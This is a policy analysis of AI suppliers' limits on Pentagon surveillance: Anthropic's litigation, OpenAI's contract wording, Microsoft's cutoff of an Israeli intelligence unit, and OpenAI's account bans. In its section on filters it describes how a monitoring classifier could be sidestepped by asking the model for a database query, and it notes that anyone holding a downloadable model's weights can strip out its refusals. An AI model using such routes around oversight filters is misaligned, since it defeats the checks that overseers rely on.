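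Henderson's reading fits a law about sabotage better than the majority's, although the majority's is not unreasonable. Congress used broader words in 2018 than in the older law, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But makers of ordinary software often limit or leave out functions, and it would be strange to call each such choice a manipulation of the supply chain. Frazier, a Lawfare contributor, similarly objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling although Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

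On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the second designation remains in force, so Claude has not returned to the Pentagon's systems despite the victory in San Francisco.

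Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its surveillance limit, because both courts accept that the Pentagon can stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes. The litigation is about how heavily the government may penalize a supplier for refusing.

### Who should decide

Amodei acknowledges in his statement that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose other contractors. He defends the surveillance limit by arguing that the law has not caught up with AI, and that Congress and the courts might well forbid some currently lawful uses if they had considered what models can do. The law on purchased data supports his argument, since neither the Supreme Court nor Congress has settled whether agencies need a warrant to buy it.

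The Pentagon holds that elected officials decide what is lawful and how to defend the country. Hegseth wrote that the President and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. On this view, a commander who relies on Claude to plan an operation can't stop to ask whether Anthropic agrees with it.

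That argument is much stronger for operations than for surveillance. Analysing purchased records of millions of Americans is seldom urgent, and an agency could settle the terms months in advance. Declining to sell something is also a veto only if the buyer can't get it elsewhere, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. He still had a short-term problem, because Claude was already part of classified systems and would take months to remove.

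Some people think the dispute was about something the Pentagon would never have done. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and called it illegal. Military agencies also have their own restrictive rules. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for instance, seldom let its staff search the American location data it had bought. If existing law and rules already prevent mass surveillance, Anthropic gave up a large customer to forbid something that was very unlikely to happen.

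However, the Pentagon's assurance depends on what counts as mass surveillance. The agencies hold that they may analyse whatever they lawfully buy. An official who accepts that view can sincerely say that the Pentagon does no illegal surveillance and still have a model read everyone's purchased location history. The Defense Intelligence Agency's restraint also dates from before language models made such reading easy, and a later Secretary could relax the rule.

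Even if the Pentagon never planned to do what the limit prohibited, a vague limit could still have been a nuisance, because the Pentagon would have had to wonder whether each new use of purchased data might lead to an argument with its supplier. A precise term, such as a ban on combining purchased records of more than a certain number of Americans without a court order, would have removed much of this uncertainty.

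Others think that neither a company nor the Pentagon should have the final say over people's privacy, because it should not depend on a negotiation between them. Amodei could change his mind, or a successor could sell what he refused to. Nobody elected him, as Hegseth said, and the Americans whose data was purchased had no part in the talks. People who hold this view can still support Anthropic in court. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, filed a brief supporting the company, and many privacy advocates want Congress to restrict data purchases directly.

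It seems right that the rules should come from Congress, because a law would apply to every supplier and to models that an agency runs itself. But until Congress acts, a company still has to decide what to do when its customer asks for something that Congress has neither approved nor banned. If Anthropic had waited for Congress, it would still have had to decide whether to do the work in the meantime.

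### What the refusal achieved

The refusal probably caused some delay. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and its contractors had to find replacements. But the delay affected everything Claude did for the military, including the intelligence analysis that Anthropic supported, and nobody has shown that it held up any work on purchased data.

The dispute's effect on public knowledge is clearer. Before February 2026, the government's purchases of personal data interested mainly specialists. News coverage of the dispute connected these purchases to AI, and Senator Wyden used the occasion to ask four AI companies about their policies. The public then learned from the lawsuits how little a supplier can see in a classified system, which the Pentagon and Anthropic already knew.

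The refusal may also have changed the terms that other companies sought. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break and later tried to add a clause on purchased data. It might not have sought the clause without the public argument over Anthropic, though that does not show how much the clause restrains.

The refusal was a weak direct limit on surveillance because the Pentagon could use other companies' models. Anthropic had bargaining power because Claude was hard to replace, but this was mostly true of specialised military work that Anthropic was willing to do. A Pentagon official admitted that its rivals were behind in that work. Cheap small models from OpenAI or Google can do most of the work of reading purchased records.

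The refusal showed that a supplier can hold to a limit under severe pressure. Anthropic kept its two terms despite an ultimatum from the Secretary of War and a presidential ban, and it told the D.C. Circuit that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A smaller company might not survive such losses. While the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a supplier that wants to refuse the same work must consider that it could lose its other military business as well as the contract. It may therefore agree to the work, or accept terms so loose that it never has to refuse.

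## The terms OpenAI and other suppliers accepted

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon for classified systems on 27 February 2026, the day the government banned Anthropic. It published parts of the agreement the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company described three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as a social credit score. It claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

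Oddly, the Pentagon accepted limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons from OpenAI within hours of rejecting them from Anthropic. It did so partly because OpenAI conceded the general principle that the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, phoned Emil Michael on 25 February, and that they had a rough framework within a day. The framework also let OpenAI build in its own technical safeguards.

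### The two versions

The version OpenAI published on 28 February begins by allowing "all lawful purposes". For intelligence work, it requires the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Executive Order 12333 and other authorities. It then rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities".

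The wording adds very little to existing law. Monitoring that needs a supervisor's approval is arguably not "unconstrained", and agencies have treated purchased data as public rather than private. Axios' *Scoop* pointed out that the wording left location, browsing and financial records from data brokers available for analysis.

OpenAI may not have realised that the Pentagon considers it lawful to analyse commercial data at scale. When someone on X asked whether the Pentagon could do this, Katrina Mulligan, who runs the company's national security work, replied that it had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* calls her answer false, at least in the Pentagon's view, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases of such data support that assessment. If OpenAI's negotiators shared her belief, they would have thought that "all lawful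 purposes" already excluded the work that Anthropic had refused.

After heavy criticism, Altman asked Michael to rework the terms, and told his staff that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March OpenAI published two more sentences. One says that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The other says the department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by buying or using commercial data about them. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement.

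| Term | What it forbids | What it leaves open | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All lawful purposes" (February) | Illegal uses | Whatever no law bans, which in the agencies' view includes analysing purchased data | Pentagon lawyers, unless a court rules |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" (February) | Monitoring of private information without any limits | Monitoring with some limit, and data that counts as public | Pentagon lawyers |
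| No intentional domestic surveillance (March) | Using the system in order to watch Americans | Americans' data that arrives with other data, and the meaning of "surveillance" | The Pentagon first; OpenAI can object |
| No deliberate tracking with purchased data (March) | Buying or using records in order to follow Americans | Bulk analysis with a different stated aim | The Pentagon first; OpenAI can object |
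| No use by intelligence agencies (March) | Direct use by the NSA and similar agencies | Work that other offices do for them | Both sides, who can sign a new agreement |

### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

Intelligence agencies have long distinguished between collecting their targets' data and picking up other people's data in the process, which they call incidental collection. Americans' messages enter the Section 702 data this way.

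The same reasoning could make much of the March terms ineffective. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of those users were Americans, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them.

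OpenAI did need a qualifier of this kind. Foreigners mention Americans all the time, so a ban on processing any information about Americans would make a model useless for foreign intelligence. But "knowingly" would have been stricter, because a command that buys data on an app's entire user base knows that Americans are in it, whatever it intends.

### "Surveillance"

Laperruque also notes that the government uses "surveillance" to mean collecting data, and has argued for years that searching stored messages for Americans does not count. The March terms mention the "use" of purchased records, which suggests that they cover analysis. However, they mention it only as a way of tracking, surveilling or monitoring somebody, so a lawyer still has to decide whether a given analysis is any of those things. Working out where a phone has been probably counts as tracking, but scoring its owner for political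 extremism might not. "Monitoring" may also imply watching over time, in which case a single question about which phones were at both of two rallies could fall outside the ban.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept he doubted that the Pentagon would regard building dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases as surveillance. He co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his point about the word "surveillance" is sound. The terms could have been as clear as Anthropic's public usage policy, which expressly covers tracking people by analysing data already collected.

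### "Consistent with applicable laws"

The opening words of the March addition could plausibly mean either that the ban stands by itself and happens to agree with the laws it lists, or that those laws define the ban, so that any lawful surveillance is allowed. On the second reading, the sentence would not restrict the analysis of purchased data, because no court or statute has clearly forbidden agencies to buy and analyse such data.

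The next sentence makes the second reading harder to defend, since it names purchased data. But it records what "the Department understands" instead of stating a prohibition. That wording might help OpenAI a little in a dispute, because the Pentagon would have to contradict its own stated understanding. It might also let a later general counsel argue that the department's understanding had changed.

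The March addition is, on the whole, an improvement, because it at least addresses the data that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over. A Pentagon official told Axios that the Pentagon's agreement to it showed the dispute was "never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The Pentagon may instead have agreed because its lawyers did not think the words would stop anything it wanted to do. The contract's definitions, if it has any, would help show which explanation is right.

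### Whether the law is frozen at signing

OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to the current standards even if they are later loosened. But Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent the policies from changing.

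The published text supports OpenAI on weapons and Jain on surveillance. The weapons clause cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, by its date, 25 January 2023. The surveillance clauses cite laws only by name and year of enactment, such as the "FISA Act of 1978", which Congress has amended many times. They mention Pentagon directives on foreign intelligence without dates. The drafters evidently knew how to tie a clause to a specific version of a policy, but they did so only for weapons, unless an unpublished clause does the same for surveillance.

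According to Small Wars Journal, President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, as part of an effort to deploy AI faster. If the new directive is looser, the weapons clause in OpenAI's contract should still hold the Pentagon to the old one.

For surveillance, a freeze would matter most if officials relaxed an internal rule, such as the intelligence agencies' 2024 framework for sensitive commercial data, which a later Director can rewrite without asking Congress. The published terms do not mention that framework. Changes that make the law stricter, such as the Chatrie decision, would bind the Pentagon anyway because it may use the models only for lawful purposes.

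### The exclusion of the NSA

A provider can enforce a limit on who uses a model more easily than a limit on what they use it for, because it can refuse to open an account. Laperruque considers the exclusion of intelligence agencies meaningful because they buy so much data. But he asks what happens in a joint task force that includes NSA staff, and whether the NSA could get another Pentagon office to run a job for it.

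Nolan reports that Mulligan apparently told a colleague that the contract does not cover work under Title 50, the part of federal law that generally governs intelligence gathering and covert action. This leaves a related gap, because ordinary military operations fall under Title 10, and units working under it can analyse much the same data.

It is also unclear how firmly the exclusion binds anyone. OpenAI quoted no contract language for it and said only that the department had "affirmed" it. Carson did not believe the exclusion was in the contract, because it would prevent agencies analysing intelligence for the war with Iran from using the models. Mulligan wrote that she would want to work with the NSA if it had the right safeguards, so OpenAI may regard the exclusion as temporary.

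### What has come out about the contract

OpenAI and the Pentagon have not published their full agreement. Some of it emerged in September 2026 through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, which produced more than 400 pages of contract papers from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a 27 February amendment to OpenAI's contract. The amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which might explain how anyone checks compliance, but the government blacked out every word of that section.

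Neither of the outlet's September reports on these papers mentions a signed version of the March addition. Axios reported on 2 March that the two sides had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it. In September an OpenAI spokesman said the signed agreement does prohibit mass domestic surveillance. His statement did not mention purchased data.

The papers also caused a dispute about model refusals. One document required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI said that it had rejected the language in a draft, and the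 Pentagon said that the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. The government promised the correct document but had not produced it by 8 September.

OpenAI's account may well be right, since companies often strike such phrases from drafts. But even if the final contract omits the phrase, OpenAI could still have delivered a model that rarely refuses. The 27 February amendment has the same heading about Mission Models, but all the text beneath it is blacked out. The draft is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model whose training would seldom lead it to refuse requests.

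### Filters, cloud servers and cleared staff

OpenAI relies mainly on controlling how its models are deployed, rather than on their training or the wording of the contract. The models run only on cloud servers, so the Pentagon has no copy on its own devices to retrain. What OpenAI calls its safety stack includes classifiers. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that these are small models that monitor a larger one and can block some of its actions. OpenAI can update the classifiers, and its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the Pentagon's staff. The company says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

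If that is accurate, OpenAI could change a filter in an afternoon and has far more control than Anthropic, which could neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor alter a deployed model.

Suppose that an analyst at a military command uploads 40,000 rows of purchased location records. Each row has an advertising identifier, a time and a pair of coordinates. The analyst asks which phones were at a certain address every week and where they usually spent the night. To apply the March terms, a filter would need to know several things:

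- **Where the records came from.** A broker's name in the file would help, but without one the rows look the same as records obtained with a warrant.
- **Whether the phones belong to Americans.** Coordinates in Ohio make it likely. They cannot show which of the owners are foreign visitors.
- **What the analyst is trying to do.** The address might be a mosque. It might also be a military base whose security officer wants to know whether a foreign spy could use advertising data to find soldiers' homes.
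- **Who will get the answer.** A request from an Army office could be on behalf of an intelligence agency.

The request does not reliably include any of this information. OpenAI could instead use a cruder rule that blocks any request to work out where phones in the United States are overnight. Coordinates are easy to recognise, so a filter could probably enforce this rule quite well. It would also block the security officer's request, but a cleared employee could review and release it.

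The cruder rule would block some lawful work, and the published terms do not specify whether the Pentagon's right to "all lawful purposes" or OpenAI's control of its filters prevails in a conflict. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, the Pentagon might even treat such a filter as a supply chain risk. The analyst could also ask the model to write a database search instead of uploading the records. The command's own computers would then run the search, and the filter would check only a few lines of code with column names such as "device" and "time", so it would catch careless users more often than careful ones.

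### Whether OpenAI can verify compliance

The Intercept doubts that a few technical experts could oversee a department with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. The department's size is less of an obstacle than it seems, because reviewers would read only the requests that filters flagged. If 100,000 people each sent 20 requests a day and the filters flagged one in a thousand, reviewers would have 2,000 requests to read a day. At five minutes each, that is about 170 hours of work, or roughly 21 full-time reviewers, which a company of OpenAI's size could afford.

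The harder problem is that a reviewer could learn little in five minutes. Someone reading the flagged request about the phones would have to ask the analyst what it was for, then trust the answer or check it with the analyst's superiors. OpenAI's engineers inside the Pentagon might hear about a project in other ways, much as Anthropic's staff learned of one through a contractor. But the contract papers describe these engineers as helping personnel install and use the system, including at combat commands, and it would be awkward for them to inspect a customer they are there to help. Their clearances would also generally prevent them from telling the public about anything classified.

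OpenAI says it could end the contract if it found a breach, but it might not do so. It would have to be fairly sure of winning an argument over words like "deliberate", and suppliers under ordinary federal contracts usually have to keep working during a dispute. OpenAI may have a stronger right to leave because its agreement began as a prototype deal, which can have more flexible terms. According to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept, Altman told employees in March that Hegseth would have final authority over how the Pentagon uses the technology.

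As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of these filters blocking a request or of OpenAI detecting a breach. That could mean that the limits work, that nobody has tested them, or that the filters miss the requests that matter. The oversight section would be the most likely place to find out, but it is blacked out.

### Google, xAI and the rest

Google accepted looser terms in April. According to The Next Web, its contract permits use for "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks. It adds that the system "should not" carry out mass surveillance at home or operate autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than OpenAI's "shall not". The phrase about human oversight might apply to the surveillance as well as the weapons, in which case the contract would allow mass surveillance as long as an official supervised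 it.

The larger difference is that OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safeguards, while Google, according to 9to5Google, must help adjust its "safety settings and filters" whenever the government asks. 9to5Google also reports that Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

More than 580 Google employees signed a letter against the deal. In 2018 a similar protest led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage. Fortune (2026) reports that Google's leadership did not give way this time, and that xAI had already accepted "any lawful purpose".

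In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to put AI on its classified networks. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the common standard is "lawful operational use". The Intercept found no oversight section in the Google and xAI documents it received, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks, so this is weak evidence that those agreements lack one.

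Because the Pentagon has so many suppliers, OpenAI's limits restrain it only to the extent that switching to another one would be inconvenient. If a filter blocked the analyst's 40,000 rows, the command could send them to Gemini, perhaps after asking Google to adjust the settings. Nvidia also publishes the weights of its own language models, which the Pentagon could run without any supplier monitoring their use.

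### Bills to put the limits into law

A statute could apply to all of these suppliers at once, and several senators have proposed one. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March. According to Congress.wiki's summary, it would restrict the Defense Department's use of AI to monitor people in the United States without an individual legal basis. The bill also allows time-limited waivers, though the summary mentions them in connection with autonomous weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced *S. 4656* (2026) on 2 June. It would bar the department from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

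The most promising route is the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that it would ban using AI or autonomous technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of the AI provisions to language from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and notes that they also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

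As Bloomberg Law describes it, the ban is clearer than OpenAI's terms. "Profile" plainly covers analysis of records the Pentagon already has. The ban also protects foreigners in the country, though apparently not Americans abroad. It might be too broad, because military police have good reasons to track suspects on bases. The final text would probably need exceptions, which could become as contentious as the word "deliberate".

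The House bill is much weaker on domestic surveillance. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the two versions and lists House provisions for reporting AI incidents and reviewing policies on autonomous weapons, but no ban on domestic surveillance. An amendment Representative Valerie Foushee proposed in June would add surveillance, profiling and tracking to the AI risks the department must address, but would not prohibit them.

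None of this is law yet. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up its bill, but the motion needed 60 votes (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House had passed its own version by 22 July. In mid-November Democrats were still trying to remove an unrelated provision on Israel (Ioanes, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, 2026). The two chambers must agree on one text, so they could still drop the surveillance ban.

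### How a statute would differ from a contract

Only OpenAI and the Pentagon can enforce their contract, so an American whose location records the Pentagon analysed has no rights under it. A statute would let inspectors general investigate and let congressional committees demand answers or withhold money. The American might also be able to sue under the statute, but would first have to find out about the analysis and persuade a court to hear the case.

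The parties to a contract can also change it privately. OpenAI and the Pentagon could sign a modification that lets the NSA use OpenAI's models, without having to tell anyone else. Repealing a statute takes a public vote in Congress, and an official can waive one only if Congress has written a waiver into it. Any such clause therefore deserves as much attention as the ban itself.

OpenAI's filters might detect a breach of the contract, but the company could seldom publish what it found. A statute can require reports to Congress. The Senate committee's summary of its bill mentions a central repository for AI incidents, although an analysis that works as the analyst wanted may not count as an incident. A separate bill from Gillibrand and Republican senator Jim Banks would require large AI contractors to report security incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours and worrying model behaviour within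 seven days. As Vincent describes the bill, the Pentagon would learn more about its suppliers, but neither they nor the public would learn more about the Pentagon.

The FBI's record shows the risk of relying on a statute alone. The bureau never obtained the court orders that Congress required for some of its searches, and it followed its other rules better after it changed its software and lawyers began reviewing searches in advance. A ban on profiling people in the United States would probably need similar support, such as a legal duty to log every analysis of purchased records and a filter that holds the results until a lawyer approves them. OpenAI's safety stack could do some of this logging and filtering, and the Pentagon could not then ask a supplier to switch it off.

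## Two occasions when a company cut off a surveillance user

Ending service is the bluntest restriction a provider has. The company can close an account without agreeing with an agency on what "deliberate" means or getting a filter installed in a classified system. Microsoft did this to an Israeli intelligence unit in September 2025, and OpenAI has done it to several groups of users apparently working for the Chinese authorities. Both cases show how surveillance users respond after losing service.

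### A million calls an hour

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* revealed that Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the NSA, was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The investigation, conducted jointly with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, drew on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on internal Microsoft documents the Guardian had obtained.

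The unit had previously used its own servers to store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the company's engineers then helped build a separate area for the unit within Azure. The unit could now store calls in bulk, from millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, and sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

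By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio. Some of that data may have belonged to other units. About 100,000 people would each have to work 2,000 hours, a full working year, to listen to that much audio, so the unit needed software to make use of it. Fortune cites an Associated Press investigation that found the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance. The military could then check the results against its own AI targeting systems.

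Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the recordings had helped plan airstrikes in Gaza and often led to arrests in the West Bank. Several insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. But one officer said that when the army wanted to arrest somebody but lacked a good enough reason, it looked in the recordings for an excuse. The base-rate problem does not protect people from this use, because the army has already chosen its target.

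### What Microsoft could see

Microsoft had already investigated once. In May 2025, after protests by its employees, Microsoft (2025) said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. The company added that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

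Neither of these limits applied to the recordings, which were on Microsoft's own servers, but a promise to customers prevented the company from examining them. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, his message to staff on 25 September, Smith wrote that the company does not look at customers' content in this kind of investigation. A second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, therefore relied on Microsoft's financial records, internal documents and messages. These supported parts of the Guardian's account by showing how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

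Microsoft presumably had many of these business records in May too, but it seems to have missed their significance until journalists told it what to look for. Storage figures alone would not have revealed the surveillance, since a television archive also stores thousands of terabytes of audio.

Some employees may have known more than the records showed. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told exactly what the data was. But the source said "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out" when an intelligence unit runs out of space for audio files. Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the inquiry looked at whether staff in Tel Aviv had felt torn between the company and the army. Several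 employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists.

Microsoft had people close enough to guess what the customer was doing, but they may have had reasons not to tell headquarters. Anthropic had a different problem at the Pentagon, where it could not see the prompts.

### Where the recordings went

On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. A spokesperson quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) said this affected "a small subset of services to only one unit" and left most of the company's contract with the military in place.

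The unit had 50 days to prepare. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which reproduces part of the Guardian's report, says the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* puts the amount at up to 8,000 terabytes. Moving that much in a week would take a steady connection of about 106 gigabits a second, which a large data centre could provide.

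Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to use Amazon Web Services. Neither the army nor Amazon responded to questions about the plan, and nobody has publicly confirmed where the recordings are now. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites unnamed military officials who told Israeli outlets that the unit had backed up its data and that the army had lost no operational capability. Those officials had an obvious reason to play down the loss. The unit almost certainly kept the data, but it may have had to rebuild its transcription and translation software around another company's services, which could have taken months.

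Amazon and Google were probably less likely to cut the unit off anyway. They provide the Israeli government's main cloud under a 2021 contract called Nimbus. According to leaked documents described by The Wire, the contract forbids them to cut off Israel even if its use of their technology breaks their terms of service, and imposes heavy financial penalties if they do. A Google spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* calls the accusations false and says that a request for proposals does not reflect a final contract.

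Microsoft's investigation continued into 2026. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the investigation spread to other military units, and that the head of Microsoft Israel and several managers left. The newspaper cites estimates that defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google within a few months, leaving Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted a smaller contract.

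Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that the findings had not changed and mentions the reported plan to move the data to a competitor. Microsoft promises to review national security contracts more closely before signing them, set clearer rules for employees who hold foreign security clearances, and give staff an anonymous channel for reporting misuse. The channel may be the most useful of these measures, because headquarters can use it to learn, without reading a customer's files, what local staff suspect.

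### The accounts OpenAI closed

In a February 2025 report on misuse, OpenAI said it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Chinese, worked mostly during business hours in mainland China, and appeared to type their requests by hand. The users asked ChatGPT to debug code for a social-media monitoring tool and to write what looked like sales pitches for it. According to the pitches, the tool searched platforms such as X, Facebook and Telegram for calls to protest in Western countries about human rights in China, and sent reports to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT translate and analyse screenshots of documents, including announcements of rallies for Uyghur rights. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used the tool as the pitches described.

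Judging by its code, the tool appeared to run on a version of Llama, a model that Meta lets people download, rather than on OpenAI's models. The ban therefore stopped the developers from using OpenAI's models to write code and promotional text, but OpenAI could not cut off the model meant to analyze the protesters' posts.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning more users who seemed linked to the Chinese government. One had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of movements by Uyghurs and others labelled high-risk. Another wanted plans and promotional material for a social-media "probe" that would look for political, ethnic and religious content. Others tried to find out who was behind a petition or who funded an account critical of the Chinese government, and ChatGPT gave them only public information. Most of these requests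 were for paperwork and basic research, not for processing bulk data.

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. The user later came back for help editing progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. They also described a large operation to harass dissidents abroad, with hundreds of staff and AI models running on its own computers. The refusal concerned propaganda, not surveillance, but it shows that a refusal may barely hinder a user who has other tools.

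OpenAI could see much more than Microsoft in these cases because it could read the conversations, and the users had typed out what they were doing. Careful users would not have put a sales pitch for a secret surveillance tool into a foreign company's chatbot. The bans may therefore be better evidence about careless officials and contractors than about the main surveillance programmes, whose staff can keep their work on their own machines.

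### What it takes to run a model without a supplier

An agency that has lost one supplier can sign up with another or download a model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and in late 2026 the gap is still a matter of months. Anyone with a copy of such a model can remove its refusals.

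A gap of several months matters little for most bulk reading. The models that inferred people's locations and incomes from their writing in 2023 were much weaker than those anyone can download today. Closed suppliers also sell small, cheap models for extracting names, translating messages and writing short summaries. The best models probably have a larger advantage in harder work, such as having an agent search for the person behind an anonymous account.

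A substitute model could also have difficulty with speech in a local dialect. Berger quotes Ran Heilbrunn, a critic of Unit 8200, who thinks the unit relied on speech-to-text programs when it needed people fluent in Arabic. If the substitute transcribes less accurately than the original, its errors will carry into every later step. But the agency could narrow the gap by using its own recordings to improve a downloadable model.

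The cost of the equipment depends on how fast the agency wants results. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published figures for its own servers, each with eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Each server read about 73,700 tokens a second on average, but more than half of these repeated earlier text and needed little new computation. For an agency reading long files that are all different, 20,000 tokens a second is a more cautious figure.

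At that speed, one server would need about 290 days to read the ten million files in the earlier example, and ten servers would need about a month. The table gives a rough budget for the first year. The prices are assumptions, and a classified building could cost much more.

| Item | Assumption | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Ten, at $400,000 each | $4 million |
| Storage, networking and preparing the room | A lump sum | $1 million |
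| Electricity and cooling | 150 kilowatts all year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour | $0.13 million |
| Staff | Eight engineers with security clearances, at $300,000 each | $2.4 million |
| Total | | About $7.5 million |

For a single reading, this is about 140 times what GPT-6 Luna would cost at its public price. But the servers could read all the files about 12 times in the year, which lowers the cost to roughly six cents per file for each reading, compared with $125 per file for a person. The agency could instead rent the same computing power for one reading for about $111,000, at $2 per GPU per hour, but it would then depend on a cloud company again.

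A recent Israeli contract suggests that the budget is of the right order of magnitude. The Jerusalem Post's *Jeen Defense wins 14.9m NIS defense AI contract* reports that the defence ministry's agreement for a local company's AI platform is worth up to 45 million shekels (very roughly $15 million) over 24 months. The price covers software development, adaptation, support and maintenance. The company's chief executive says its systems can work without an internet connection and are meant for intelligence as well as operations. A foreign supplier could not easily switch off a system of this kind, though there is no sign that the ministry bought it to replace what Microsoft switched off.

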